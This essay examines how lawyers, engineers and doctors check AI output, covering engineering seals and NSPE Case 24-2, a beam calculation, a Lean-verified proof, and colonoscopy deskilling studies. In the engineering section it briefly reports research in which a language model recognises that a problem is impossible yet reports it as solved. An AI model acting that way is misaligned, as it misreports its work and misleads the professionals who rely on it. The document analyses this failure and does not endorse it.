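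*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) argues for strong restraint. According to the paper, hallucinations obscure the reasoning behind an output, and fluent, human-sounding text encourages lawyers to accept it without question. A lawyer who trusts the text is then less likely to discover that its stated grounds are false. The paper concludes that legal guarantees of explanation and human oversight may become formalities, which would threaten judicial independence and fundamental rights.

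Her argument is more convincing for judges than for advocates. A court can assess an advocate's brief on the law and facts it presents, without knowing how the advocate came up with the argument. But a judge's written reasons are supposed to be the actual reasons for the decision. If a model suggests an outcome and then supplies a justification, checking every citation won't show whether the justification had anything to do with the outcome. Judges have also missed false citations. Gultekin-Várkonyi describes a federal judge in New Jersey who withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained fabricated quotations and referred to a case that seemingly never existed.

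Judges who have dealt with these errors have generally not wanted to ban the technology. Sharp called AI a useful tool in litigation and expected its role to continue. Ropes & Gray quotes Vice Chancellor Will's view that generative AI in legal work "is not inherently problematic." In Will's view, it may benefit litigants and courts by lowering barriers to justice, though careless use carries significant risks. A person who can't afford a lawyer may have no realistic source of legal help other than a chatbot.

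The Guardian reported that most of the AI-related errors in British proceedings in 2026 came from people without legal qualifications who represented themselves, often in employment tribunals. These people are also the least able to check what an AI system tells them. They have no professional licence to lose, and they may not know where to look up a case. Sharp's judgment describes a taxpayer who gave a tribunal nine invented decisions and then asked how it could be sure that the tax authority's cases were genuine. The tribunal told her that the judgments were on free public websites, which she had never heard of.

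## Engineers who must take responsibility for designs made with AI

In the United States, licensed engineers put a personal seal on finished plans, and they may do so only if they were in responsible charge, which means direct control and personal supervision of the work. Like a lawyer's signature on a court filing, the seal vouches for the content, but it also vouches that the engineer controlled the work while it was in progress. This requirement is awkward to apply when a model nobody can inspect produces the whole design.

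### What the seal certifies

In training slides for engineers, North Carolina's transportation department, NCDOT (2026), lists the main duties of responsible charge under the state's rule. The engineer must know the project's needs and limits, have the authority to change or reject work before it is finished, keep the calculations, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. If anyone disputes that the engineer met these duties, the engineer has to prove it.

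The definition from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US professional body, explicitly excludes an engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them. Licensing boards act against engineers who lend out their seals. According to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, an engineer in the US Virgin Islands testified that his only role in a set of land surveys was to let someone use his seal on them. An engineer who sealed an AI model's drawings without taking part in the design would be in much the same position.

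### Case 24-2

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on professional conduct, though it cannot suspend a licence. Its Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an experienced environmental engineer, "Engineer A". A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A drafted the report with one AI tool and produced the plans with another, which was new to the market and which Engineer A had not used before.

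A checked the report carefully, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client was satisfied with the report, although it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board judged the report partly ethical. A was competent in the subject and had kept the document under A's direction and control by reviewing it thoroughly. But A had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had not cited the necessary technical sources. The board found nothing wrong with using an AI drafting tool for the plans, but it concluded that A had acted unethically by sealing them without having kept responsible charge of the tool and its output. The board considered that technical work generated by AI needs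 at least as much scrutiny as work done by a person.

The missing safety features were an omission, a kind of error that doctors and lawyers struggle to find in AI advice. Engineers can find omissions more easily when a regulation lists the required features, because they can check the design against the list, which Engineer A apparently did not do.

The board compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the results. The comparison fits less well when the engineer asks for reasons, because an intern who left out a safety feature can usually say whether they forgot it or thought it unnecessary, but a model's explanation may not reflect why it actually left the feature out.

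It is also unclear how early the engineer must be involved. NSPE's definition excludes a review of finished work, yet the board accepted that A had controlled a report that began as a complete AI draft. A had at least supplied the information, refined the prompts and monitored the site for over a year. An engineer can come closer to meeting the definition by dividing up the task. *Calculation models*, guidance from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, recommends asking a language model about one step at a time, such as the bending resistance of a beam, and requesting the formula and the clause of the design standard. The engineer can then make each decision before going on to the next.

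The board considered A poorly supported without the mentor, not incompetent. It contrasted A with an engineer in a 1998 case who bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting people design highways even if they had never done so, and then offered design services in a field where he had no experience. Software does not make up for a lack of competence in the subject, and A's case suggests that an engineer must also know the tool.

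The opinion is inconsistent about disclosure. In its discussion, the board reasons that the duty to credit other people's work called for disclosure because AI had shaped both documents so much. It then concludes that A had no duty to tell the client unless the contract required it, and advises engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

### What regulators expect

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which brings together the US licensing boards, adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. In it, the council holds engineers responsible for AI output, tells them not to use AI to practise outside their competence, and expects independent checks. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors reproduced the statement in full in a letter to its licensees, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering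 and Surveying* (2026), and told them that Idaho has not adopted it into law.

North Carolina's licensing board, in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires an engineer to control all the data that goes into the system and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Reproducing the output is easy for a single beam. But if software has chosen a roof layout from thousands of alternatives, an engineer can confirm that the layout is strong enough but cannot repeat the search by hand. The board does not explain whether confirming the result would count as reproducing it.

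Canadian regulators differ on how unusual AI is. In Alberta, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) tells engineers to treat AI results like those from other software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that the results are accurate and appropriate. Unlike a calculator, however, a language model may give different answers to the same question.

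PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, acknowledges in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) that engineers cannot inspect the internal logic of most tools built on language models. Under the guideline, engineers should test a tool on problems with known answers, see how its output responds to changes in the input, and record where it fails. Because these tests can't fully verify an opaque tool, someone must also review its output independently before the engineer relies on it. Engineers must record the tool's version and disclose AI use that materially influences their work. If someone complains, PEGNL will look for evidence of these steps.

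These rules would probably have caught Engineer A earlier. APEGA tells engineers not to use AI tools whose risks and limitations they lack the training or experience to understand, and PEGNL expects them to study a tool's documentation and validation before using it.

British guidance for engineers is less binding. The Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026), published with the Royal Academy of Engineering, asks engineers to consider the risks of AI but describes its contents as principles, not rules. Surveyors, by contrast, have had a professional standard on AI since 9 March 2026, according to RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement*.

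The Institution of Structural Engineers gives more practical advice on independent checking. For the more demanding categories of check on British road structures, it says the checker should not use the model that helped with the design, or any product built on it, because the check could then miss the same problems as the design. To follow this advice, firms have to find out which foundation model each of their tools runs on. The Institution also warns that language models cannot calculate reliably, but that warning is a poor guide to current models because it dates from June 2025 and quotes an answer from GPT-4.

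Independent checking also depends on engineers who can do the work themselves. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* suggests keeping AI design tools from the most junior staff until they have shown they understand the process.

### Why disciplinary cases are hard to find

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a regulator disciplining an engineer for relying on AI. Lawyers have already been suspended. In the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026), a lawyer was suspended for six months after he submitted a brief containing hallucinations and made false statements about his use of AI.

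The lack of cases is weak evidence that engineers are checking AI work properly. A lawyer's opponent has a strong reason to look up the citations, but few people have as strong a reason to recalculate an engineer's beam. A beam that is too weak may also stand for years if the floor never carries its full design load.

A board can also discipline an engineer for a bad design without finding out what software produced it. In 2025 Florida's engineering board fined an engineer $1,000 plus costs for sealing deficient structural documents for a duplex renovation, and barred him from structural work until he passed a 16-hour examination, according to FBPE's *Final Order Joseph Simmons, PE* (2025). The published summary does not mention AI, and the negligence charge could have been the same with or without it. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, proposes in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange*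 (2026) that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool and whether the engineer used it properly under professional oversight. If boards published the answers, their disciplinary records would be more informative.

Experiments show some of the ways models fail at engineering. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 failed every test problem that required it to write instructions for two commercial programs that analyse building frames. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) reports that two general-purpose models also scored zero on ten problems. Stronger models have since appeared, and many of these failures were formatting errors that stopped the analysis program from loading or running the file, so an engineer would have noticed them at once. *Language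 models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a more worrying failure, in which a model can recognise that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved.

One remedy is to leave the calculations to conventional software. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes an AI design system with a separate calculation engine, whose results for simple beams were within 1% of the textbook solutions. This is good evidence that the engine calculates correctly, but its results also depend on the load and other assumptions entered.

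### Checking a beam

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system for a steel beam that spans 6 m between two simple supports and carries 20 kN per metre. The system proposes a beam with a section modulus, a measure of how well its cross-section resists bending, of 300 cm³. The steel can withstand a stress of 275 MPa, and this example ignores safety factors.

For a load w and a span L, the largest bending moment is

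M = wL² ÷ 8 = 20 × 6² ÷ 8 = 90 kN m

Dividing this by the strength of the steel gives the section modulus the beam needs:

90,000,000 N mm ÷ 275 N/mm² ≈ 327,000 mm³ = 327 cm³

The proposed beam is too small. The engineer rejects it without needing to know why the system selected it, and picks one with a section modulus of 350 cm³ instead.

But the system had treated the room above as an office, and the client intends to fill it with paper records, so the true load is 30 kN/m.

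| Load | Largest moment | Section modulus needed | Stress in the 350 cm³ beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kN/m | 90 kN m | 327 cm³ | 257 MPa |
| 30 kN/m | 135 kN m | 491 cm³ | 386 MPa |

Under the true load, the stress in the beam is 40% more than the steel can take. The engineer's recalculation was correct, but it used the system's load and so approved a beam that was too weak. Applying a safety factor of 1.5 to the assumed load would have led the engineer to a 491 cm³ beam, which can carry the records but with no margin left.

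The engineer cannot find this mistake by checking the calculation. The engineer has to ask the client what the room is for, so North Carolina's requirement to verify the input data matters as much as its requirement to reproduce the output.

Engineers were making such mistakes with ordinary software before they had language models. Building Engineer's *Structural engineer alerts authority to inadequate steel beam designs* describes beams that passed because the designers had treated them as fully restrained, that is, held against sideways buckling along their whole length. Another engineer assessed them without that restraint and found them inadequate. The calculation above also assumes full restraint, so even a 491 cm³ beam might fail if the floor did not hold it in place. A safety report in Building Engineer's *CROSSUK* describes calculations that treated RAAC, a lightweight aerated concrete,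 as normal structural concrete. The person who reported it worried that a building's owner would think the assessment was thorough because it included calculations.

In both reports, the people probably at fault lacked the right qualifications and had used commercial design software. A chatbot is even easier to use, and it may add an assumption about restraint or materials that the user didn't enter.

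### A proof that nobody has to follow

Mathematics shows how far output checking can go when a claim is exact. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. He published no paper, only code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code runs to 17 million lines. Written versions of the proof exceeded 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

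A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. Experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described this work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof appeared.
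2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several programs, written in different languages, checked the raw proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

These checks did not require anyone to understand the argument or know how Claude had found it. Torres points out that the checks do not explain the proof, and mathematicians will want an explanation for the ideas in it, but they can already rely on the result. A proof is not necessarily more reliable just because people can read it. On the same day that Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the hypothesis, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

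The first check still required experts to judge whether the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. They could do this because the statement is short and its terms have exact definitions, which the claim "this floor is safe" lacks. A computer could validly prove that the 350 cm³ beam withstands 20 kN/m, but the beam would still be too weak to hold the client's records. To make the claim complete, someone would have to specify the future use of the room, the condition of the supports and the quality of the workmanship, which all require judgment or inspection.

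Engineers can still benefit from the approach, since software could check the precisely specified parts of a design, such as stresses under given loads and compliance with numerical limits in a building code, leaving engineers more time to examine the assumptions. If so, North Carolina's board would do better to require that engineers be able to verify a result than that they reproduce it. The Lean community verified Alpöge's proof in a day, though no mathematician could have reproduced it by hand in that time.

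### Licensing the people who build AI

Responsible charge applies to the engineer who uses the model, and usually not to the people who built it. In a 2025 article in the *Washington University Law Review*, Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers too. They would need standardised training and proof of competence before they could build commercial products. They would also help write binding technical and ethical standards, and a professional tribunal could take away their licences for malpractice.

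She starts from the problem that neither customers nor regulators can look inside AI systems to tell good ones from bad. In her view, governments lack the expertise to regulate design in detail and are vulnerable to industry influence, and people who sue technology companies rarely succeed. A licence would act earlier, on the engineers making the design decisions, and would give them grounds to refuse when an employer demands that they release a product too soon.

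Her best example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for COVID-19, some in four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how the developers trained and tested the tools, and concluded that none was ready for use on patients. A competent professional could have avoided those errors without being able to explain any single prediction. This partly answers the objection that a licence can't make a model transparent. Developers could take responsibility for the training data, the testing and the stated limits of the product, even though they could not meet the test of responsible charge for each answer.

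The lack of agreed standards is a more serious difficulty. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, has considered treating software engineers as professionals in malpractice cases but doubts that this suits AI engineers, whose field is young and has little consensus on good practice. Sharma replies that fields develop such a consensus through professional institutions. That may be true in the long run, but until a consensus forms, a tribunal would have trouble deciding what counts as malpractice, and early standards could lock in methods that soon become obsolete.

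Licensing also restricts who may compete. Sharma acknowledges this risk and recommends ways to limit it. Large companies can afford training and licensing more easily than small firms or volunteers who publish free models. If hundreds of people contribute to one foundation model, it is not obvious whose licence should be at stake when the model gives bad advice about a structural beam.

Some bodies have taken small steps in this direction. APEGA requires Alberta's licensed engineers to validate and authenticate any AI products they create in their practice, but this doesn't apply to developers without an engineering licence. BCS, the British institute for information technology, wants AI professionals to register with a professional body, according to the Engineering Council's *Engage October 2025* (2026). NCEES president Elizabeth Beckett has asked whether licensing should extend to new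 fields that pose a risk to the public, without covering everything.

The proposal fits specialised products best. A firm that sells beam-design software could have a licensed engineer take responsibility for the software's validation tests, its limits and each new version, using standards that structural engineers already accept. The developers of the underlying foundation model could not test it for every profession that might use it, and may never learn that someone is using it to size beams.

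## The colonoscopy study and the unknown long-run effect on skill

Nobody yet knows whether professionals who use AI for years keep the skill they need to check its output. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics already record the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which a doctor finds at least one, so researchers can use ordinary medical records to track how well doctors find adenomas without AI over time.

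### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks suspected polyps on the screen during the procedure. It is not a generative model and offers no advice or reasons. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others, and the same doctors still did many procedures without it.

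The researchers compared these unaided procedures with those from the three months before the tool arrived. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its arrival, while doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they had the tool, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 procedures done without it, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), with declines at all four centres and for most of the doctors. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

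It is less clear that patients were worse off. The doctors found an average of 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure in both periods, and they found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest change.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who regularly use AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when a polyp detector was running. If that is the explanation, the doctors had changed their habits rather than lost an ability, and they could presumably start searching the whole screen again. A change of habit is also more plausible than a loss of ability after three months.

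### What else changed in Poland

The trial randomised which days used AI, but the comparison between the periods before and after AI arrived was not randomised, so anything else that changed at the same time could have lowered the detection rate.

One large known change is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take other patients from their waiting lists. The study covered 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382, including those with AI, in a second period of about the same length. Patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients, and a doctor with more patients to see may look less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether doctors had become less careful.

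The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but was slightly younger. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether a patient was over 60, but they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of patients. New staff are a less likely explanation, because the study included only doctors who worked in both periods.

Chance may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points. A centre that does unusually well for three months will often be closer to its average in the next three, whether or not it introduces AI.

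Earlier randomised trials suggested that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, but the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Perhaps their own searching had deteriorated so much that the tool made up only part of the loss. A change in patients or working pace could also have lowered the rates both with and without AI, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

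The journal later printed letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better studies to establish whether the effect is real.

### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closest to repeating the Polish study. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of an AI tool, and measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

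The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the tool, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

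The Norwegian results don't rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a final rate of about 23% to 31%. For the less experienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors for three years at one centre in Japan where half of the rooms had AI. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 procedures. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change. As in Poland, these doctors were still using AI for other patients, so continued use does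 not always cause a visible decline. But because every doctor had access to AI, nobody can tell how much they would have improved without it.

The study also raised doubts about using the detection rate to measure skill. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the tool may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers give the numbers as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They think unmeasured differences between the patients are a likelier cause, because the cancers averaged 2 cm across and a doctor should be able to see them without software. If Henry and East are right, a doctor's detection rate could rise while the doctor got worse at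 finding the growths that matter most to patients.

### Programmers learning a new library

The Polish study concerned skills that doctors had practised for decades, but a beginner who uses AI from the start may never acquire such skills. In the best experiment on this, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none had used before. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

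The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Shen did the research as part of a fellowship. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to solve them on their own. Debugging is also the skill people need to check code written by AI.

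Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
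| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who used the assistant to understand the library did about as well as those without AI. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better at learning to begin with, so we can't tell from the table whether a novice who copied their method would get the same score.

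The experiment lasted about an hour, and the researchers told participants to work as fast as they could, which probably encouraged some to delegate the work to the AI. At a real job, people who learned little on the first day might catch up over the following months, or fall further behind if they delegated every new task.

Research over a longer period has had mixed results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records more strongly showed a pattern associated with AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true of users linked to the rosters of two elite contests. Among recent entrants who reached one of these contests, those who shifted more towards the pattern even tended to do better without AI. The paper's explanation is that contests without AI admit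 people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute.

### Trainee doctors and lawyers

Medicine has few studies of this kind, although trainees need practice most. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, which is generally optimistic about AI in medicine, warns that early-career doctors who rely on AI too much may fail to acquire essential skills. *Ontological deskilling* describes the mechanism as a loss of opportunities to repeat a task, be corrected and consolidate what they have learned.

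*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that trainees detected more adenomas with AI. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for research. In a small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors who had trained with or without AI and reported better quality in the later work of those who had trained with it. This result is encouraging, but with so few doctors, one talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

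There appears to be no comparable study of lawyers. Shen and Tamkin cite research on legal questions in which less skilled people benefited most from AI, but it covers only work done with AI's help. They also describe an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they lost access. The same could be true of a junior lawyer who writes memos with AI. The supervising partner would see good work and have no reason to suspect that the junior could not write it alone, or could not find a mistake in it.

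### Skills that people no longer need

In a letter about colonoscopy, Van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing a skill is harmless if nobody needs it. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can attend to something else. A doctor who puts less effort into scanning each frame for polyps could put more into exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths to remove. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilot.

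An American study gives the argument some support. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at Veterans Health Administration hospitals, in which detection rose with AI whatever the doctor's skill. If the tool is always available and its benefit is large enough, patients could gain even as their doctors become worse at working without it.

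A rough calculation shows how large the benefit would have to be. Suppose that AI really does reduce unaided detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, and that detection with AI is 8 points above the original rate, or 36.4%. If a clinic does a share u of its procedures without AI, its overall rate stays at 28.4% when

36.4(1 − u) + 22.4u = 28.4

which gives u = 8 ÷ 14, or about 0.57. The clinic would come out ahead as long as AI was running in at least 43% of procedures.

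But the 8 points come from trials that compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it at the same time. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that exposure to AI had already weakened the doctors in some of the comparison groups. If so, the 8 points should be added to 22.4%, not 28.4%. Detection with AI would then be 30.4%, and the clinic would need to use AI in more than three quarters of its procedures to exceed its original 28.4%. If detection with AI were 25.3%, the rate the Polish centres achieved, the clinic would stay below 28.4% even if it used AI in every procedure. These figures also count every adenoma equally. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths from it.

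Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if people can no longer manage when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. A doctor knows when the tool is switched off, but will find it much harder to notice that a black box is misleading, because its screen looks the same whether it has missed a polyp or there was none to find. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model, already in use in hospitals, that was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. Researchers discovered this by testing the model independently, after routine use had failed to reveal it.

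Doctors also still need the skill to find growths that the tool may miss. Polyp detectors help less reliably with sessile serrated lesions, which are precancerous growths that are harder to see than ordinary adenomas. A doctor who waits for the software to mark something may miss them.

The comparison with calculators works best when nobody has to check the machine's answer. Regulators have accepted the use of AI to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reviewing the results. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an AI system used this way detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. But where the law relies on a professional to catch the software's errors, safety depends partly on that person's unaided skill, so the skill cannot be treated as obsolete.

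### How large a study would have to be

To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the number of procedures needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is

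7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 820

The Polish study had 795 and 648 procedures in its two groups, slightly too few by this standard. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times the required number of procedures.

The formula treats every procedure as independent, but procedures by the same doctor tend to have similar results. If different doctors work in the two groups, researchers have to multiply the sample by

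1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of procedures per doctor and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between doctors. With 43 procedures per doctor and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.84, and each group needs about 1,500 procedures by 35 doctors. If ρ is 0.05, it needs about 2,500 procedures by 59 doctors. Comparing doctors with their own earlier results reduces this problem, though they may still respond to AI in different ways.

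Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures per phase in each experience group, to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The formula above gives about 1,370 for that comparison. Their less experienced group was too small to have a good chance of detecting a fall as big as the Polish one, but their experienced group was large enough, at least before allowing for clustering among only six doctors.

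### Designs that could settle the question

The main weakness of the Polish study was its lack of a comparison group, which more procedures would not fix. Researchers could recruit centres that do not yet use AI and randomly choose which ones receive it now and which wait. They would test how well every doctor performs without AI, at the start and at regular intervals for several years. Changes in the waiting group would show how skill develops without the tools, as doctors age, gain experience or see new kinds of patient. Centres that do not yet use AI become harder to find each year as more hospitals buy it.

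Budzyń and colleagues propose randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without AI in random order. These need fewer doctors because each serves as their own comparison. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, a doctor who starts with AI will carry that loss into the period without AI, and the trial will underestimate the harm. Crossover trials are better for testing whether a loss of attention ends when doctors stop using the tool.

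For professions that use language models, researchers would first need a measure as convenient as the adenoma detection rate. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) offers a simple template. Participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final round, though this may be because people who find puzzles difficult ask for more help. A similar study could randomly assign lawyers access to AI for a year and test them before and after on researching an unfamiliar point and finding errors planted in a brief.

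Somebody would have to supervise the unaided tests. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and 25% of participants used AI after being told not to. The researchers got reliable results only after moving to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

### Rules that depend on expert review

The FDA's exemption for decision support, a lawyer's duty to check citations and an engineer's responsible charge all rely on the reviewer being competent. None of these rules includes a test of whether the reviewer is still competent after years of working with AI.

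Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 5% of cases and doctors catch 90% of it, so that dangerous advice reaches patients in 0.5% of cases. If the doctors' skill declines until they catch only 80%, the figure doubles to 1%, although the unchanged model would still pass the same tests. If the model also improves, so that only 2.5% of its advice is dangerous, the figure returns to 0.5%. A regulator who looked only at harm to patients would see no change, but patients would now depend much more on a system that nobody can inspect. The decline in skill would become visible when the model failed in a new way or went out of service.

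Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and that doctors regularly practise with it switched off. Licensing boards could make similar checks when professionals renew their licences, since an examination at the start of a career is weak evidence of skill 20 years later. Practising without AI lowers detection only modestly in the short run. If the tool adds 8 percentage points to the detection rate, a clinic that switches it off for one procedure in 20 will find an adenoma in about four fewer patients per 1,000.

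Such practice may not preserve skill. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of the procedures in the study without it, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule for practice. If AI caused their detection rate to fall, that much work without it was not enough to prevent the decline.

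## European law on explanation and on liability for opaque products

In the European Union, people affected by an opaque system have some rights that do not depend on a professional's ability to check it. They can demand an explanation of certain automated decisions, and they can claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. A revised directive that takes effect on 9 December 2026 makes such claims easier to prove when the product is technically complex.

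### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information. The court that had to enforce the ruling was unsure what the company should hand over, so it asked the EU's highest court, which answered in February 2025 in Case C-203/22.

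According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough. The datenschutz notizen article *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* points out that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either, because the explanation has to relate to her own case. Publishing all of a model's weights would therefore not meet the duty.

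The court suggested telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. Suppose the operator required a score of 60 and she had 55. The company might tell her that she would have scored 63 without a missed payment from 2022, but only 57 with another €300 a month in income. She could then check whether she had missed the payment. The company can find these figures by running the system again with altered data, so the method also works on a black box. With a language model, the company would have to repeat each run several times because the answers vary.

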